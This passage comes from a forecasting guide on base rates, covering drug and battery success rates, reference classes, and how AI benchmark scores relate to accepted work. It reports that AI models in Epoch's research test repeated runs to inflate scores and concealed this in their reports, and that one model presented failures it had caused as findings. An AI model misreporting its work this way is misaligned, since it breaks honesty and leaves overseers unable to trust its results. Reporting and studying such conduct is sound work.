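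The recount has its own weakness, because it removes articles based on what happened later. A claim about a drug that was under review and then failed would still be among the 83, so 14% may be slightly low. A better recount would exclude every article about a drug that had already completed its trials, whether or not the drug won approval. The difference should be small, since regulators approve about nine in ten of the drugs they review. This exclusion rule would also suit a new count, because a forecaster can apply it to a new announcement without knowing the outcome.

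### Cases that are still unfinished

*Censoring* means that some cases have not reached the endpoint yet but still may. Counting all of them as failures makes the base rate too low. The survey *Factors Affecting Combination Trial Success (FACTS)* asked investigators in 2017 what had become of 113 early trials of drug combinations. Only two combinations had won approval, which is under 2%, but many of the others were still in development. Allowing for that, the survey estimated that 12.4% would eventually win approval, with an interval from 0 to 25.5%. This estimate is about seven times the raw rate, but it is very uncertain because it rests on only two approvals.

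Leaving out unfinished cases tends to make the rate too high, because successes often show up sooner than failures. A drug counts as passing Phase I as soon as Phase II begins. A failure may never be announced, so Wong and colleagues waited 360 days after the last Phase I trial, or 900 days after Phase III, before counting a programme as ended. In the most recent data, many failed programmes had not yet reached those limits, so they were left out. The success rate for cancer drugs jumped from 2.5% in 2014 to 8.3% in 2015, the last year of the data. Wong and colleagues warn that the 2015 figures are very likely too high for this reason.

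A forecaster with a rough estimate of *F* can correct for late successes by dividing the observed success rate by *F*. Suppose 10 of 200 battery announcements from three years ago have led to a product, and in older data a quarter of the successes arrived within three years. The 10 then represent about 40 eventual successes, so *p* is about 20% instead of 5%. This correction becomes unreliable when *F* is small. If only a twentieth of successes arrive that early, the same 10 would imply that all 200 announcements eventually succeed.

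The safest way to tell "never" from "not yet" is to follow the cases for long enough. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal condition that follow-up must last at least as long as the longest delay among eventual successes. Its example is a leukaemia trial. When the data were cut off at one year, patients were still relapsing or dying up to the last weeks, so nobody could estimate how many would stay well. With more than seven years of data, the survival curve is flat for over a year at the end, which suggests that most of the patients who were going to relapse had already done so. The tutorial also describes a test of six cancer trials, each analysed at an earlier and a later date. The early estimates of average survival sometimes differed considerably from the later ones, and the direction of the difference was unpredictable.

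Waters and Prasad nearly meet this condition. They followed the articles for a median of 15 years, and the slowest success took 12.1. But they could follow articles from 2009 for only about 11 years, so they would have missed a success that slow. This is another reason the 14% is probably a little low. Success in energy technologies has often taken more than 30 years, so almost any count of recent announcements would fall far short of the condition.

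### Survivors, headlines and changing endpoints

Survivorship bias makes the success rate look too high, and a sample that contains only successes can't be used to estimate the rate at all. The 32-year median that Gross and colleagues found among successful technologies helps estimate *F*, the distribution of time to deployment, but it is compatible with almost any value of *p*, the probability of deployment.

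Eight of the 12 technologies that reached the endpoint did so within 40 years, so *F*(40) is about two thirds. This excludes LED lights, which had not reached it. An invention's chance of widespread use within 40 years is then 60% if 90% of new energy inventions eventually succeed, but about 3% if only 5% do. Both success rates are consistent with every number in the study. Saying that "new energy technologies take about 32 years" implicitly assumes that all of them succeed (*p* = 100%).

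To estimate *p*, a forecaster needs a list that includes failures, such as the IEA's catalogue of energy technologies. But the IEA's 20% and the 32 years can't be combined in the formula, because the 20% applies to products already on sale and the 32 years are counted from a laboratory prototype. Both parts of the formula must have the same starting point and endpoint, and estimates from different studies rarely do.

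Studying only today's successes can also distort *F*, because it tends to miss the slowest technologies. One that will take 80 years to spread may not look like a success yet. The median delay then comes out too short, which adds to the error from leaving out *p*.

*Selection by headline* happens when cases enter a count because they attracted attention. Waters and Prasad searched for words such as "breakthrough" and "landmark", which writers also use when a drug is about to be approved. The search therefore picked up the five late articles, which made the success rate too high and the delay too short. Headlines about disappointments cause the opposite error. A list of solid-state battery companies that missed their deadlines, for example, is a poor basis for estimating how often battery companies miss deadlines, because companies that met theirs are less likely to be on it. The solution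 is to set the search rule before knowing the outcomes and include every case that fits.

A *changing endpoint* means that the count and the forecast concern different events. This usually makes the forecast too high, because events that are easy to count, such as a first trial or an approval, tend to come before the ones people care about. The success rate for the 101 basic science articles is 27%, 19%, 5% or 1%, depending on whether success means a randomised trial, a favourable trial, a licence or extensive use. Someone who hears "19% succeeded" and takes it to mean treatments in hospitals overestimates the rate almost fourfold, since only 5% led to a licence.

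Sometimes a count from a further stage can fill the gap. Large drug companies won approval for about 13% of the active ingredients they had in trials. In *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval*, 49% of newly approved drugs entered the top 3,000 products by sales within a decade. Multiplying the two suggests that about 6% of the ingredients in trials at such companies end up among the top 3,000. This estimate is rough because the two rates cover different companies and years, but both are rates per drug. Chancellor's 6.7% can't be used in place of the 13%, because it is a rate per programme.

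### Signs that a quoted base rate is unsafe

The table lists warning signs that a forecaster can usually spot in a press release, a report or a news story.

| Sign | Likely error | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The rate comes from fewer than about ten successes and has no interval | Either direction | Add two successes and two failures, and calculate the range |
| Every case on the list succeeded | Chance of success far too high | Use the list only for the delay |
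| A median delay appears without a success rate | Deployment looks certain | Find *p* before giving a date |
| Recent cases count as failures | Rate too low | Use older cases, or divide by the share of successes that arrive that early |
| The count leaves out unfinished cases | Rate usually too high | Ask how long each case had to fail |
| Some successes were almost finished when the announcement appeared | Rate too high and delay too short | Exclude all cases that were at that stage, including failures |
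| Someone guessed the stage rates | Usually too low | Ask how often cases pass after surviving the earlier stages |
| The count ends at approval or first sale, but the forecast is about wide use | Rate too high and delay too short | Add the missing stage, or change the forecast |
| The success rate and the delay come from different studies | Either direction | Check that both start and end at the same events |
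| The rate gives no period or covers every type of case | Either direction | Look for a recent rate for the same type |

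## Deciding whether an AI claim belongs with drugs and batteries

Correcting a base rate helps only if the rate comes from the right class of past cases. For a new cancer drug, that class is fairly easy to choose. An AI model that reads X-rays is harder to classify because it could be grouped with medical devices, other software, earlier AI models, or broad inventions such as electricity, which have very different histories.

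### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Every case belongs to many classes, each with its own rate. For example, a dementia drug that a large company has just put into human trials has a 6.7% chance of approval if the forecaster treats it as a drug programme and 5.3% if they treat it as a neurology programme. As an active ingredient from a large company, it has about a 13% chance of approval for some condition. A common rule is to use the narrowest class that has reliable records, but the rule doesn't determine which class to use when two narrow classes have different rates, as they do here.

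The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that defining probability differently doesn't remove the problem. Someone who treats a probability as a personal degree of belief still has to decide which records should guide that belief.

In a 1993 paper, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo contrasted the *inside view*, a forecast based on the details of a case, with the *outside view*, a forecast based on the record of similar cases. Kahneman had once worked on a team that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. When he asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams, the expert, who until then had been as optimistic as everyone else, recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

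Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a routine method. In Flyvbjerg's records, rail projects cost on average about 45% more than estimated, and roads about 20% more. A planner can add the typical overrun for that type of project to the budget, and the British government began recommending this in 2004. The method suits railways because many past projects went over budget for similar reasons.

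AI announcements have no such obvious class, so a forecaster has to judge which past cases are similar enough. The most useful test is whether the problems that stopped earlier cases would also affect the new one. If most new batteries fail because of manufacturing problems, the battery record is a poor guide to a product that doesn't need manufacturing.

### Five causes of failure

Many drugs fail because an effect seen in the laboratory or a small trial turns out to be weak or absent in patients. AI has a close equivalent. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this reveals very little about how well GPT-4 could practise law. The exam mostly tests subject knowledge, a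 strength of language models, and largely leaves out practical skills that are harder to measure.

*Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts newsletter article about the essay, quotes another of the essay's examples. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

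Benchmark scores also become less informative over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that the best models often score close to the maximum on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. Test questions also leak into training data. A high score, like a good result in mice, therefore needs to be discounted. But an AI developer can often test a corrected model on fresh cases within days, while a drug company may need years to run the equivalent test.

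Manufacturing problems have delayed batteries and superconducting tape for years, but they hardly affect software. Every copy of a model is identical to the original, so there is no equivalent of a new battery factory's low yields or General Motors' failure to reproduce Envia's cell. But every answer uses computing power, which costs money. If an answer costs $5 to produce and saves $3 of someone's time, few people will pay for it until the cost falls.

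Trials and licensing affect only some uses of AI. A company that wants to sell software for diagnosing cancer generally needs a regulator's permission, while a company that puts a stronger model into a chatbot can offer it to hundreds of millions of people the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, accept that this kind of release is nearly instant but argue that having access to a model is different from using it.

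A shortage of capital often stops battery and materials companies between the prototype and the factory. AI developers also spend heavily, but they pay most of the cost of training a model before they announce it. After that, they need computers to run it, which they can add as customers arrive. A shortage of capital is therefore more likely to limit how many people use a model than to keep it off the market.

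An individual AI model is more likely than a drug or battery to be displaced by better rivals, but those rivals make forecasts about AI in general more likely to come true. Users who switch to a better model usually keep the ability they wanted, because the new model has it too. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, but GPT-4's successors can still answer bar exam questions. A forecast can therefore usually assume that an ability will last, even though it should assume that any named model will be replaced soon. The exceptions are abilities that a developer removes on purpose, for example because they are dangerous.

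So only the first cause, effects that disappear outside the laboratory, affects nearly every AI claim. A forecaster who gave an AI claim the 6.7% success rate of drugs entering human trials would mostly be counting obstacles that AI doesn't face.

### The case for a slow impact

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI faces many other obstacles later on. They divide the path to social impact into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. In adoption, people and firms choose to use the products. Diffusion, in their sense, is the slower change in organisations, laws and habits that lets a society benefit fully.

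Narayanan's slides on the same ideas, *AI as Normal Technology*, match each stage to a different kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure invention, so a record score is evidence about that stage only. Studies of how much a tool improves people's work measure innovation, surveys measure adoption, and economic statistics measure diffusion.

The stages move at different speeds. Between invention and a useful product, the main difficulty is reliability. An AI agent that gets each step of a task right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only about 36% of the time, if the errors are independent. Customers will encounter the failed runs, which a demonstration can leave out.

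Developers also learn from use, much faster in some fields than in others. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to collect evidence on real roads.

Adoption and diffusion depend on people. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to reorganise their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up a part of the work that wasn't causing the delay. If drafting takes a tenth of the time a legal case needs, instant drafting saves a tenth at most, and it may save nothing if both sides then file longer documents.

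Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities keep improving quickly. They say a new model's performance, whether impressive or disappointing, should not change how convincing their view is, because the limits on the pace of change lie outside the technology. If they are right, a forecaster can largely ignore benchmark news when estimating economic effects. But their view is also hard to test soon, because rapid technical progress doesn't count against it.

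### Replies to the slow view

*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a LessWrong essay, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor chose the wrong reference class. Electricity and the personal computer took decades to spread, but the essay treats AI as more like search engines, social media and smartphones, which took years. The choice of class changes the estimated delay several times over. One reason to favour the faster class is that most potential users of AI already own a suitable phone or computer.

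The essay also questions whether AI belongs in any existing class, because earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, while AI does some of the thinking itself. Many past predictions of upheaval were wrong, but dismissing a new one for that reason alone would also have meant dismissing the predictions that came true. This is a fair objection to relying on a single historical class, but it doesn't supply a rate or a date, so a forecaster who accepts it still needs other evidence.

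Second Thoughts suggests two ways AI could spread faster than earlier technologies. Factories had to change to suit electric motors, but AI may become flexible enough to fit into existing jobs. New companies that rely on AI from the start may also take customers from more cautious firms. Software development already shows some of this. According to the LessWrong essay, AI writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But the people who build Claude Code know it unusually well, so their experience is a poor guide to adoption at a bank or a hospital.

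Narayanan and Kapoor have also made testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The LessWrong essay reports that language models already forecast better than the median member of the public, and that a linear trend would have them matching, but not yet beating, the best human forecasters by mid-2027. The essay also cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most debates. Winning a debate is much easier than getting someone to act against their own interests, so the experiment is weak evidence against the second prediction.

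The two sides are closer on the near future than their titles suggest. The essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how large the eventual change will be. For a forecast with a deadline in the next few years, both views support discounting "most firms will have reorganised around this" much more heavily than "a product will be able to do this".

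### How past AI forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI ability have recently been too low. In 2021, the best model scored 6.9% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for high-school students. That year the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict later scores. Their median forecast for mid-2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model passed 50% in June 2022, three years early, and by early 2025 the best models scored about 97% on a 500-problem sample.

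A larger test came from a 2022 forecasting tournament, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 169 participants were subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with proven records of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI.

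| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best high-school students. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of its six problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), and mathematicians were shocked by how soon it happened. On the squared-gap score, where 1 is the worst possible, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% forecast scores 0.84.

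These results are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because they all stem from the same rapid progress in language models. But the same people, who underestimated that progress, were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

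The AI questions were about test scores, while the climate questions were about the price and output of working equipment. Part of the contrast is therefore between ability and deployment, and would remain even if AI and hardware were equally easy to forecast. The contrast alone doesn't show that people are too sceptical of AI and too trusting of hardware.

Forecasts about the effects of AI have been less accurate than forecasts about its abilities. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In his slides, Narayanan shows demand for radiologists growing for decades, and adds that nobody seems to have identified an ability at which they still beat AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions in 2021 for the years up to 2026. Narayanan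 and Kapoor call the technical predictions eerily accurate but say that those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

The 69-year gap between two forecasts in a survey of AI researchers is a poor measure of deployment delay. Sarma and colleagues report that the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. They describe the later date as one that requires economic deployment as well as ability, but the survey asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. The gap therefore mostly shows how much the wording of a question can change the answer.

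The trend in earlier scores is the best starting point for judging a claim that AI will reach a certain score. In the tournament, extending the current trend was more accurate than the individual forecasters. That trend is little help in judging a claim that a job or an industry will change.

### Mathematics in 2026

The gap between an AI result and the finished product is smallest in mathematics, because a proof is itself the product and in many cases a computer can check it. Someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from what came before. People then mainly need to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about.

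In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on November 20 with Claude models that the company had not released.

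djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them, which gives the count a fixed denominator and avoids selection by headline. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses a similar safeguard, checking lists that mathematicians had drawn up years earlier, and found that AI had helped to solve three of the listed problems in 2026 by August.

Companies often announce AI successes without saying how many attempts they made. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published ten proofs, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. A much larger release on October 6 did include the number of problems tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. The model fully solved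 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried.

That 6% is close to the 6.7% of drug programmes that win approval. But drug companies announce a candidate and then spend a decade finding out whether it works, while OpenAI's model failed on more than 3,600 problems before OpenAI announced anything. Someone forecasting whether AI will solve a particular open problem could therefore start from 6%, or higher with a newer model, but after reading that AI has solved it, they should start by putting the chance that the claim is true close to 100%.

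The first few days after the release support this. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in advanced mathematics. The withdrawals amount to 0.8% of the 372 results, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.5%. The final rate may be higher, because four days is a short time to find errors in hundreds of long papers. The 42% of results with a complete Lean proof are less likely to be wrong than the rest.

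The proofs were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took, very roughly, $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each published result cost about eleven times that, or $1,100 to $11,000. The most famous result in the release, which took far more computing than the others, showed that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie within a narrower strip than had been proved before.

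The gap is small only if the endpoint is a correct proof. If mathematicians must understand a result and build on it, most of the work was still to come. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written soon after the release, reports that people had understood almost none of the proofs. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the solved problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

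Practical use is further away still, and Aaronson knew of no direct application for any of the 372 results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly in audio, images and radio, but the improvement is so slight that Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. Aaronson does expect some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them. A forecaster would then have to estimate a long delay from little data, as with a new material.

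Software security has a similar split. A researcher can prove that a program has a security flaw by demonstrating an attack, so the discovery is easy to check. But *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports that databases of known flaws are growing much faster than databases of flaws that attackers have used, so counting discoveries would exaggerate the growth in attacks.

### Sorting a claim by its task

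These differences suggest choosing a claim's reference class by what still has to happen between the AI model's output and the endpoint, regardless of the announcement's description of the model.

| Type of task | Example | What remains after the announcement | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | A proof in Lean | Confirming that the statement is the intended one | Treat the result as finished |
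| Digital | A legal brief or a change to a program | People must judge the output and accept it | The trend in AI scores, reduced by the share of outputs that people accept |
| Regulated | Software that diagnoses patients | Evidence from real use and a licence | The approval record of similar products |
| Physical | A drug or crystal that an AI model proposed | Every step that any other drug or crystal must pass | The counts for drugs, batteries or materials |

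Many claims fit more than one row. A driverless taxi depends on software, but it also needs a permit and has to work on real streets. The forecaster should include the obstacles from every row that applies, and the one that takes longest to overcome will usually determine the deployment date.

The right row for a claim depends on its endpoint as well as its technology. GNoME's prediction that a crystal is stable is a checkable claim, since a calculation can test it. "Someone will make this crystal" is a physical claim, and "a product containing it will be on sale by 2035" also depends on manufacturing and customers. A drug designed by an AI model belongs with other drugs. Its estimated chance of approval should start near 6.7% when it enters human trials, or near the rate for its disease area, and move up only if AI-designed drugs have done better in the later phases too.

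Wide use needs an extra step in every row, including the first, because people may not read a finished proof or buy a good legal tool. A forecast that a fifth of law firms will use such a tool therefore needs its own adoption rate and delay.

The rule is least certain for digital tasks that people find hard to judge, such as writing a business strategy. An automatic test can't show whether the strategy is good, and the company may not find out for years. A benchmark score is therefore weaker evidence for these tasks than for programming, where a bad answer often fails as soon as someone runs it.

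## From benchmark score to accepted work

An automatic test can check thousands of AI outputs cheaply, but clients and employers apply a stricter standard. The *accepted share* is the fraction of test-passing outputs that the people responsible for the work would also accept. For a digital task, multiplying an AI's score by this share gives a forecast of how much of its work would be useful. Researchers have measured the accepted share most carefully for one kind of programming task.

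### Code that passes the tests

Anyone may read the code of open-source software and propose changes to it. A *maintainer*, one of the people in charge of a project, decides whether to merge each change into the official version. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024, contains 500 faults that people had already fixed in 12 such projects. For each fault, the AI model receives a description and the code from before the repair. It passes if its change makes hidden tests succeed without breaking anything that worked before.

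In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, reported what maintainers thought of such changes. It showed four maintainers from three of the projects 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. It also showed them 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, without telling them which changes came from people.

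The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had once accepted all of them. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that many of the refusals were probably due to small unfinished details and personal judgement. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted rate is 34/68 = 50%, meaning that they accept its changes half as often as the human ones.

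On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score. METR's counts imply that the models passed the tests in about 56% of attempts, so the adjusted acceptance rate was about 32% and the accepted share of passing changes was about 57% (32/56). METR says that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the passing changes. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points and the accepted share falls to about 38%.

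The adjusted share compares AI work with human work, while the unadjusted share better indicates how many changes equally strict reviewers would accept on first review. The adjustment also adds uncertainty that METR's intervals leave out, because it is based on only 47 human changes. The 95% interval for the 68% human acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted share could be anywhere from 47% to 70%.

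The maintainers refused some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they didn't fix the fault or broke other code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes if it meant being accepted by the maintainers.

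The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. Automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainer acceptance, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the gap appeared to narrow.

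METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what AI can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a review. METR expects better instructions to remove many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human changes. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old, and the study covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

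### Flawed tests and leaked answers

OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores a month earlier. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 often failed. Software engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Others checked for additional repairs that nobody had requested. If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

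The audit also found *contamination*, meaning that a model has seen a benchmark's questions or answers during training. The tasks come from public code that AI developers widely use as training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge.

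Contamination raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, so a score of 80.9% may be too high or too low. The strict tests also affect METR's calculation, which assumes that maintainers would refuse every change that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on 31 failed changes for 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one task. But the flawed tests OpenAI found were concentrated among hard tasks, so METR may have slightly undercounted the acceptable AI work.

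OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of those. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete repairs, a problem human reviewers found in 9.4% of all tasks.

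### Whether AI saves developers time

Even acceptable code might not save time, because somebody has to write the instructions, review the result and repair it. METR tested this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose the ones for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. This surprised METR, partly because the best models then could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR later wrote that the maintainers' refusals make the slowdown slightly less surprising.

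A second trial began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the original group finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new group was 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the real speed-up.

The main problem was that developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back certain tasks for the same reason. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore lost many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once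 found it hard to say how long each task took.

METR thinks the measured speed-up is probably an underestimate, because the missing cases would probably have shown larger gains. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but can't say by how much. The 19% slowdown is still METR's cleanest result, but it applies to tools from early 2025 and is a poor basis for forecasting 2027.

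### Paid freelance projects

Most paid work has no automatic test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of real freelance projects, including floor plans, animated advertisements, 3D models and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark contains 240 projects, and the median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

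When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best result at 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5's result represents 38 of the 240 projects, with an interval of about 12% to 21%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, which covered only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current rate is probably higher.

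Part of the increase comes from a more generous set-up. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours and a second agent that criticised its drafts. If every attempt used the full $150, each accepted project would cost about $950 in computing, compared with the $633 freelancers charged on average. A client would also have to sort through about five failures for each success.

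The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human reviewers with an AI judge. It tuned the judge so that its overall acceptance rate for four earlier AI systems matched the human rate of 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, respectively 2.9 and 2.3 times the human rates. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a judge of this kind can show which model is better but not how much of its work a client would accept.

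One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how the judge can go wrong. The task was to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge would have to open the 3D file in the right program to notice the problem, and current AI agents are poor at operating such programs.

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, also relies on human judgement. Experts write the tasks privately, which reduces contamination, and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole. OpenAI also has an automated grader, but it agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

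These benchmarks still leave out much of an ordinary job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect higher-scoring AI to be more useful, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job. The Remote Labor Index, for example, excludes projects that require talking to the client.

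### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested six AI models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would receive, one attempt per task and no human help.

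*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

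A report can meet most of its requirements and still be unusable because of one serious error, so a score of 65% on requirements doesn't mean that 65% of reports would be accepted. The remaining 35% may also contain the hardest parts of the work, so the score doesn't mean that models are two thirds of the way to doing the job.

Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including the two in the title, all fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. Those two models lead Epoch's own index of AI capability. The test makes AI look slightly worse than it is, because Epoch removed a simple chart-making task, which it now partly automates, after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on most first attempts.

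In October, Epoch tested whether AI models could do AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips, asked them to invent a better way to train a model, and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

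Both models also submitted misleading reports. They had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by luck, and their reasoning records show they recognised that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. A company using such a model for research would therefore need people to check every result, which would reduce the time saved.

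Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training, but neither fully matched it. This suggests that carrying out an idea can be as hard for AI as coming up with one. The test covers only one human method, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

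### Studies that test outdated models

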